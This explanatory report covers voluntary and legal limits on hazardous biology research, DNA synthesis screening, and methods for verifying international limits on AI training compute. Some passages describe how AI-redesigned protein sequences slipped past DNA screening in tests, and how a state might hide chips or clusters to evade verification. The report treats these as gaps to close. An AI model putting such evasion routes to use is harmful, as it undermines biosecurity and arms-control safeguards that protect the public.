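Much hazardous biology is legal. The Biological Weapons Convention bans work with a hostile purpose, but a scientist who makes a virus more infectious in order to study it breaks no treaty. Limits on such work have come mostly from scientists, funding agencies and the companies that sell research materials. These groups can act much faster than governments negotiating a treaty, but they have little power over anyone who ignores them.

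### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Because the virus causes tumours in laboratory animals, colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

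In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked researchers everywhere to pause the experiments the group considered most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". That can only refer to research that outsiders could see, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that would use the same methods.

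The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. Riskier experiments required more isolated laboratories and bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The scientists agreed to keep postponing a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared hazards failed to appear.

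The pause was fairly easy to keep. It covered only some experiments, and few laboratories had the skills to do them. A laboratory that stopped did not fall behind as long as its rivals stopped too. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the central technique, both signed the appeal, so nobody could dismiss it as an attempt by latecomers to hold back the leaders. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, which left less to disagree about.

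Researchers became less careful about following the rules once they had more to gain. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but in 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such experiments could show which natural strains to watch, while critics feared an altered virus would escape.

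In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in their work and later extended it to about a year. No signatory appears to have broken it. But the two teams had already finished the disputed experiments and published their results during the pause, so the moratorium delayed only further research. The researchers resumed work in January 2013 in countries that had settled their rules.

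Scientists disagreed about how dangerous the work was. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such research in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, such an accident would happen less than once in billions of years. With scientists this far apart on the risk, a voluntary pause was unlikely to last.

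In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began to review proposals individually. A funding pause is easier to enforce than one requested in an open letter, because few laboratories can work without grants, but funders still have to decide which experiments it covers. NIH concluded that coronavirus experiments it had helped to fund in Wuhan fell outside its definition, and critics still dispute that judgement.

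A broader American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) argued that researchers had used subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight. In May and June 2025, NIH issued notices on carrying out the order, including one on terminating or suspending research, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the White House's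 approval of the replacement to 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain research abroad. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) says that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while this one is based on an experiment's possible consequences. A list is easy to apply but misses organisms that nobody thought to include. Judging consequences avoids that problem but requires the kind of prediction on which Fouchier and his critics differed so widely.

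Other countries use different powers. Canada requires a licence to work with most human pathogens, whoever pays for the research. The Netherlands made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal. China's 2021 biosecurity law requires approval for high-risk biotechnology research. An American funding ban can therefore stop a project at an American university without stopping a similar one funded by a foreign government or a private donor.

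### Heritable genome editing

A child who develops from a gene-edited embryo can pass the changes on to their own children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create such children until the procedure was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had simpler ways to prevent infection. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not stopped him, partly because there was no obvious authority to report them to.

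A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and his university dismissed him, according to BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes*. China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed a similar experiment but did not go ahead after the health ministry called it premature.

The norm also has considerable legal support. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. None expressly allowed it. The US Congress prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. Scientists have repeatedly called for a worldwide moratorium, but governments have not agreed on one.

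Three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were recently considering embryo editing for human pregnancies, according to Undark (2026), although Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Manhattan Genomics and Preventive had not said which diseases they would target, according to *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025). Bootstrap Bio may have planned trials in Honduras, where it might avoid American rules, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing.

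Three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025 and repeated the call that November. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that the technology is ready. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026) adds that there is little medical need for the technology. Better editing methods could weaken the safety argument, but the ethical objections would remain. A company that has paying customers and can choose where to operate also has more reason to test the norm against heritable editing than a university scientist, who risks losing a career.

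### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of DNA and mostly the same form of the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

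In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and urged researchers not to create them. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China had funded related projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years.

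Participants at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. None of these measures is binding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity specialist, told The Biologist that he was disappointed there had been no immediate moratorium.

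Agreeing on which research to restrict is harder than agreeing that mirror bacteria are dangerous. Mirror molecules might make long-lasting medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins could be a key step towards a living organism. Researchers would give up little today if only the finished organism were banned. Banning those earlier steps would be a better test of their restraint, because it would stop work that some of them want to do now.

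### Screening orders for DNA

Suppliers can restrain people who do not share these norms. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies. A company that screens orders compares each one with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA. It then fills the order, asks questions or refuses it. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the most useful point of control, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic depends on it and few companies make complex genes.

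In 2002, scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which made the risk of misuse clear. Private organisations took the first steps to prevent it, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey's *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. In 2009, five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders (EBRC, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022).

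Yassif, of NTI, estimated that the consortium held about 80 per cent of the world market and inferred that roughly one order in five went unscreened. That estimate is undated and probably old, and it may overstate the unscreened share because companies outside the consortium can screen too.

Screening puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost modest but says that the market favours companies that avoid it. Screening also takes up a larger share of the order price as DNA gets cheaper. If it costs $2 to screen an order, that is 2 per cent of a $100 order but 10 per cent of a $20 one. A company that screens may also lose legitimate customers who dislike questions and delays. These costs add to the prisoner's dilemma that DNA sellers already face over suspicious orders.

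Screening can deter people without being universal. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If eight suppliers in ten screened and each caught nine dangerous orders in ten, a buyer who placed a dangerous order with a random supplier would face a 72 per cent chance of refusal. Many would not risk it, since a refusal could also lead to a report to the police. Monrad and colleagues therefore want to keep buyers uncertain about which suppliers are lax. But this would deter only people who fear being caught, and a government with its own laboratories would not need a supplier.

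### The rules in 2026

| Place | Rule on screening | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal research money, and through them their suppliers |
| European Union | Commission proposal of December 2025 | Nobody until the European Parliament and member governments approve it |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary |
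| China | Biosecurity law of 2021 | Researchers doing high-risk work, but the law does not specifically require DNA suppliers to screen |

The United States published voluntary guidance in 2010 and attached conditions to research grants in 2024. President Trump's May 2025 order called for a revised framework within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 August without new guidance, leaving suppliers unsure which standards applied, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The revised framework came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

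Federally funded researchers in the US will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, will test the screening software instead of relying on companies' own assurances. New benchtop machines will have to refuse jobs that approved software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

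The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. A supplier that also serves buyers the policy does cover may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with only private customers gains little by doing so. A later president could also revise the policy without Congress. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, reports that the biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but questioned whether NIST would have enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said screening was only one of many tools and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

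Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate version would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies called for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies would bear little of the cost, but the DNA companies' support fits the account of the prisoner's dilemma, since those that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to screen too.

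Large companies may also welcome rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) finds this worry largely unpersuasive because the market is competitive, cheap screening tools exist and regulators can adapt the standards to different businesses. It describes a fragmented market, whereas IFP describes a concentrated one because it is referring to complex genes, which fewer companies can make.

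American law could also influence suppliers abroad. AEI puts the US share of the industry at 55 per cent, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions for selling in the American market could spread screening without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly. The pressure would be weaker on suppliers with enough customers elsewhere, and China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. ChinaTalk wants the two governments to discuss screening in their AI talks because it would cost both little and would not require either to slow its AI development. It would also require little trust between them, because each would be protecting its own population.

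### How AI strains these safeguards

Screening software has traditionally looked for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. AI design tools can propose proteins whose sequences look different but that might work in a similar way. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study published in *Science* in October 2025 in which some redesigned sequences escaped detection in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. It is encouraging that the researchers warned the companies first, but a less responsible group might not have. The companies may also need further fixes as design tools improve.

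One answer is to judge a sequence by what it is likely to do. American rules were due to move in that direction on 13 October 2026, but the government had not issued the promised guidance by the start of that month, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). The November policy told NIST to decide which sequences should cause concern. Predicting function is harder than finding a match, and software that is too cautious will delay harmless research. AI can help with this too, and at least one start-up says its model can identify engineered pathogens.

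AI could also help people who lack laboratory skills. In a randomised trial, chatbots using models from mid-2025 did not make novices significantly better at laboratory tasks. But a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the result less reassuring, because newer models may give better advice, whereas they might not have helped much if the novices had failed only because they lacked practical experience.

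Designing an organism is also becoming easier for experts. In August 2026 *Science* published work in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functioning viruses that infect bacteria, which could lead to new treatments. These designs still have to be made into physical DNA, so better design tools make control over DNA supplies more important. Research rules have changed less than the tools, and the July 2026 policy on hazardous research calls for monitoring the dangers of AI but does not ban its use in that research, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

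### What one defector can undo

Scientific norms work best when few people are able to break them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each capable laboratory has a 99.9 per cent chance of respecting a norm in a given year. With 20 such laboratories, the chance that all of them respect it is about 98 per cent. With 1,000 equally trustworthy laboratories, it falls to 37 per cent. Cheaper equipment and better AI tools can therefore weaken a norm by increasing the number of capable laboratories, even if nobody's attitude towards it changes.

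A breach also matters more in some fields than in others. He Jiankui's experiment changed the lives of a few children, but their edited genes could not spread through the population like an infection. There was time for other countries to condemn him and for China to imprison him and change its law. A person who released a dangerous virus or a mirror bacterium might face the same punishment, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. The threat of a ruined reputation deters people who want to cause harm far less than it deters scientists who want a career.

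A single defector can end restraint by removing the reason for it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their findings on nuclear fission secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and Szilard and others then published too because the information was already out. The recombinant DNA pause avoided this problem partly because one laboratory's experiment would not have made the others' precautions useless.

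Few developers can build frontier AI, just as few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1974, but the AI developers would give up far more by stopping. If a developer broke a pause and released its model for anyone to download, no later punishment could take the model back. In that respect, the release would be closer to Joliot-Curie's publication of his fission results than to He Jiankui's editing of human embryos.

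## Verifying limits on AI development

The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 trusted one another to comply. Rival governments that agreed to limit AI training would want evidence of compliance, because a secret training run could give the government that broke the agreement a lasting lead. Most verification proposals resemble nuclear safeguards but would track advanced chips instead of plutonium. Inspectors could already count chips, but finding out what the chips are doing without exposing a developer's secrets requires equipment that is still at the prototype stage.

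### What a verifier would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the declared computing happen as described? Do the resulting models comply with the rules? Did the declared data centres run any other large, unreported jobs? Does anyone have a large, undeclared cluster of chips? A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so close monitoring of known sites gives little assurance if nobody looks for hidden ones.

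A working paper that the American research organisation RAND released before peer review covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. To check compliance with a rule such as a ceiling on training or a duty to test models before release, a verifier mainly has to establish which models, data and code the developer used. Full compliance would not prove that the rule was a good one, because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, and developers can make a model more capable after its main training.

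### Why chips are the place to start

Training a model takes chips, electricity, data and algorithms. Electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up little space. Baker and colleagues therefore think inspectors can account for chips less intrusively than for the other inputs.

Few companies make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the fast memory they need. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 factories produce cutting-edge AI chips. A country could hardly build a secret chip industry without these suppliers, so a verifier can start counting chips at the factory.

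Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts. But 5,000 need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and each new generation of chips does more work with the same power. In their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for buildings.

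### Declaring, reconciling and inspecting

Verifying a limit on AI training would start with each country declaring its AI chips, who owns them and which sites house them. Developers would keep records of what their large clusters ran.

The verifier would then compare these lists with the records of chip factories, exporters and buyers. Every chip that left a factory should appear at a declared site or come with proof that it was destroyed or sold abroad. Because the Chinese company Huawei also designs AI chips, the verifier would need production records from China as well as from Nvidia and its suppliers.

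Inspectors would visit the declared sites, check the identities of a random sample of chips, and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart point out that nuclear treaties have allowed this kind of monitoring. Governments could make inspections easier by moving chips into fewer buildings. The chips' owners could still use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

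### Checking what the chips do

The chips that train a new model can also run a finished one for paying customers. An agreement that banned both uses would be easy to check, since inspectors can confirm that chips are powered off, but it would shut down a large business. A temporary halt to both is therefore simpler to verify than a permanent limit that lets ordinary use continue.

One way to check a training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier reruns a few randomly chosen segments on trusted computers and checks whether each saved copy leads to the next. This takes far less computing than the original run, but the developer has to hand over its most valuable secrets, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

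*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working draft, proposes protecting those secrets with equipment added to existing data centres. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic between servers. The developer would keep the records, and the verifier would receive only a hash of each one, a short code that does not reveal the record's contents but would no longer match if anyone altered it.

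Later, the verifier would choose a random sample of the hashes. The developer would enter the matching records into a computer system with no outside connection, where each side's computers would repeat the work and compare results. Only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the work was permitted, would leave the system. Neither country would have to trust a chip made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the first stage, recording a cluster's traffic, and leaves analysis of the records to other methods.

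Random sampling lets a verifier check a data centre by repeating only a small share of its workloads. If one workload in every 1,000 breaks the rules, a verifier that repeats 3,000 chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one forbidden workload, whether the data centre ran a million workloads or a billion. This assumes that the records are complete and that the verifier recognises violations.

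Frequent checks will also produce false alarms. If software checks a million workloads a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will raise ten false alarms daily. A party that cheated could blame a real violation on a technical fault, while a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations to determine whether an alarm was caused by a fault or a violation.

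A cruder method limits the connections between chips, so inspectors don't need to look at code. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas text answers to customers contain very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could answer questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables with existing technology. However, the restriction might also block permitted work with images or video, and a change in training methods could make it less effective.

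### Hidden sites and whistleblowers

Checks on declared chips do not cover undeclared ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's proposal, treats secret data centres as a separate problem that is more political than technical.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The main clue is the cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Inspectors would need purchase records, electricity data and tips from intelligence agencies to decide where to look.

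People who work on a secret project may also reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that anyone who notices a false statement has a safe way to report it. Anonymous channels and financial rewards could encourage such reports.

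If each of 300 people in a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Real employees do not decide independently, because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years before a defector revealed the programme's scale. AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

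### A worked example

The following count uses invented figures for one country.

| Entry in the accounts | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered, according to manufacturers and exporters | 1,000,000 |
| Destroyed or sold abroad, with proof | 100,000 |
| Expected in the country | 900,000 |
| Declared, and confirmed by inspectors | 870,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |

Suppose that the agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If the missing chips worked together, they would reach the limit in

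10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

The 30,000 missing chips are only 3.3 per cent of the expected total, but even 1 per cent, or 9,000 chips, would be enough to complete a forbidden training run in about 11 months. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with small percentage errors at large plants. The chips might be in a secret data centre or a warehouse, or they might only seem to be missing because of poor record-keeping. If all 30,000 were H100s running in one place, they would draw about 39 megawatts, and satellites should be able to find a site that size.

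Errors in measuring what the declared chips do could matter even more than the missing chips. Over 100 days, the 870,000 declared chips provide about 2.1 billion chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). If the verifier could explain only 95 per cent of that time, about 104 million chip-hours would be unexplained, compared with 72 million from the missing chips. Adding up measurements from different sites would partly cancel random errors but not a bias in the measuring method.

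Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent. It used public information and looked only for large facilities, so governments that could demand sales records should do better. But they would start with millions of chips whose location is not publicly known.

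If the verifier tracked every new chip from the factory, it would have to solve this problem only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is technically feasible and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They leave aside the legal and political obstacles, which would be considerable because the industry is worth so much money.

### What exists and what needs research

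Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle answer all four of their questions, so the whole system need not fail if one layer does. The table lists each layer with Scher and Thiergart's estimate of how long its closest equivalent would take to design and install.

| Layer | State of readiness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Limited versions exist but would probably not withstand a determined government | 1–4 years |
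| Devices that record network traffic | Designs exist; analysis and secure manufacture need work | 2–5 years |
| Power and other sensors, combined with repeated workloads | Needs better analysis and computers that both sides trust | 1–3 years for sensors, 1–6 for a trusted data centre |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon; reliability uncertain | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon; reliability uncertain | Under 1 year |
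| National intelligence | Already in use; hard for others to confirm | Under 1 year |

A registry of chips would also take less than a year, and chips that report their location would take two to four years. Scher and Thiergart say they have "low confidence" in most of these estimates, which assume political determination like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without it, even the simple measures could take much longer.

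The cost of verification depends largely on whether existing chips can stay in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya wants added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For the same 4 million chips, that means less than $12 billion, and ideally below $1.2 billion. These are targets for a system that nobody has yet built at scale. Precise monitoring might need millions of sensors, one for every chip, while one sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

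The UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on a pilot that used secure hardware to test a model confidentially. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of verification researchers, says it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Developers have their own reason to want such proof, since it would help them detect tampering. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would mark a model's outputs so that others could prove where they came from. This would confirm what a declared model did but would not reveal an undeclared one.

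Work on the harder problem of verification between rival governments is at an earlier stage. The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot system for repeating workloads, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test in which an independent team would try to defeat the checks on two servers with eight H100s each. The results would be made public even if the checks failed. This is a good way to test a security claim, but the test would use only 16 chips, and an agreement would cover thousands. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is also laboratory work, based on the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip.

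*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technical mechanisms that treaty proposals depend on, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run complied with the rules, "do not yet exist at governance grade". Harack and colleagues were more hopeful in 2025. They judged that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two assessments are compatible because the first describes current equipment and the second describes what a well-funded programme might achieve.

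Governments that needed an agreement sooner could rely on access to each other's sites instead of technology. They could station inspectors in data centres, restrict the connections between chips and turn off any cluster they could not check. Scher and Thiergart think this could make many agreements verifiable even at short notice. But each country would have to admit its rival's inspectors to some of its most sensitive sites, and this kind of exposure has often prevented arms control.

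### Limits and proposed replies

Better algorithms are the most persistent problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that, each year, such improvements cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. In the worked example, a model that first took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The 30,000 missing chips could then train it in 11 days instead of 96.

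Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would work for longer. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They think verification should cover the newest and most capable models, which would give governments time to understand them and prepare defences before others caught up. Limits on chip production or on costly experiments with algorithms could extend that time.

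Spreading AI training across several sites weakens any rule that covers only giant data centres. Google has already trained Gemini models this way, and researchers are reducing the amount of data that the sites need to exchange. The proposed response is to track chips wherever they go and monitor smaller clusters too. That would subject universities and small companies to inspection, along with the firms that worry governments most. If ordinary gaming chips became useful for large training runs, tracking AI chips would no longer be enough, and verifiers would have to rely more on informants and intelligence.

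Smuggling would leave gaps in the chip accounts. Verifiers could check each transfer from factory to data centre and give chips identities that are hard to forge. They could also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responded to servers in known places. Chips could be designed to stop working unless an authority renewed their licences, which would let a verifier disable a chip without finding it. But this works only if the chip's security holds, and security features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Older chips without such features would also remain in use for years.

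Chip accounting cannot track openly released weights, because anyone can copy them and a small model can run on a laptop. Once a model is public, societies can only prepare for what people may do with it. An agreement could therefore require approval before release and keep the weights of the most dangerous models in a few guarded data centres, where inspectors could monitor their use. Protecting those weights against the most capable governments could take many years.

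Some research also needs little computing power. A small team might discover a better training method long before anyone used it in a large run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on the research itself, but acknowledges that studying such checks could help people evade the limits. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts with the necessary skills. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, one of them Scher and Thiergart's, included monitoring where researchers work. Such monitoring would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and inspectors would have to judge what scientists intended to do with their ideas.

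### Why biology offers less to count

Inspectors face that problem of intent throughout biology, where they can't count anything as scarce or as visible as advanced chips. Synthetic DNA comes closest, but a single small delivery may be enough, because organisms reproduce. Chips do not, so a country with 1,000 hidden chips would need a factory to turn them into 30,000.

A finished AI model, like a germ, is easy to copy and to move without leaving much trace. Limits are therefore easiest to verify before and during training, when a developer still needs thousands of chips in places that inspectors can visit. Dangerous work in biology never has to become that large or visible.

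## Deterring a breakout from an AI agreement

Early evidence of cheating did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, because other governments could not agree on a response. If a country broke out of an AI agreement, other governments might have only months to agree on one. Detection would deter cheating only if it came early enough for them to act and the cheating country expected them to act.

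### A model of the response window

The economist Li Gan has worked out this timing in the most detail. In the scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either could secretly keep improving it. The follower can advance through its own research or through diffusion, by picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

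If the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy, so the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own slower research. The leader's response window is those 12 months minus any time it needs to restart.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

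| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan derives these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two countries split control equally, getting 2 each, unless one breaks out successfully and takes all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

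The countries can pay for monitoring. Let m be its intensity, measured as the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret programme, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of exposing a breakout in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Write T for the payoff from a successful breakout, C for cooperation and R for the race. Cheating does not pay if

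m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

Each country pays η for a unit of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Cooperation can therefore hold if

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

In words, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. The right-hand side is 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, so the response window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

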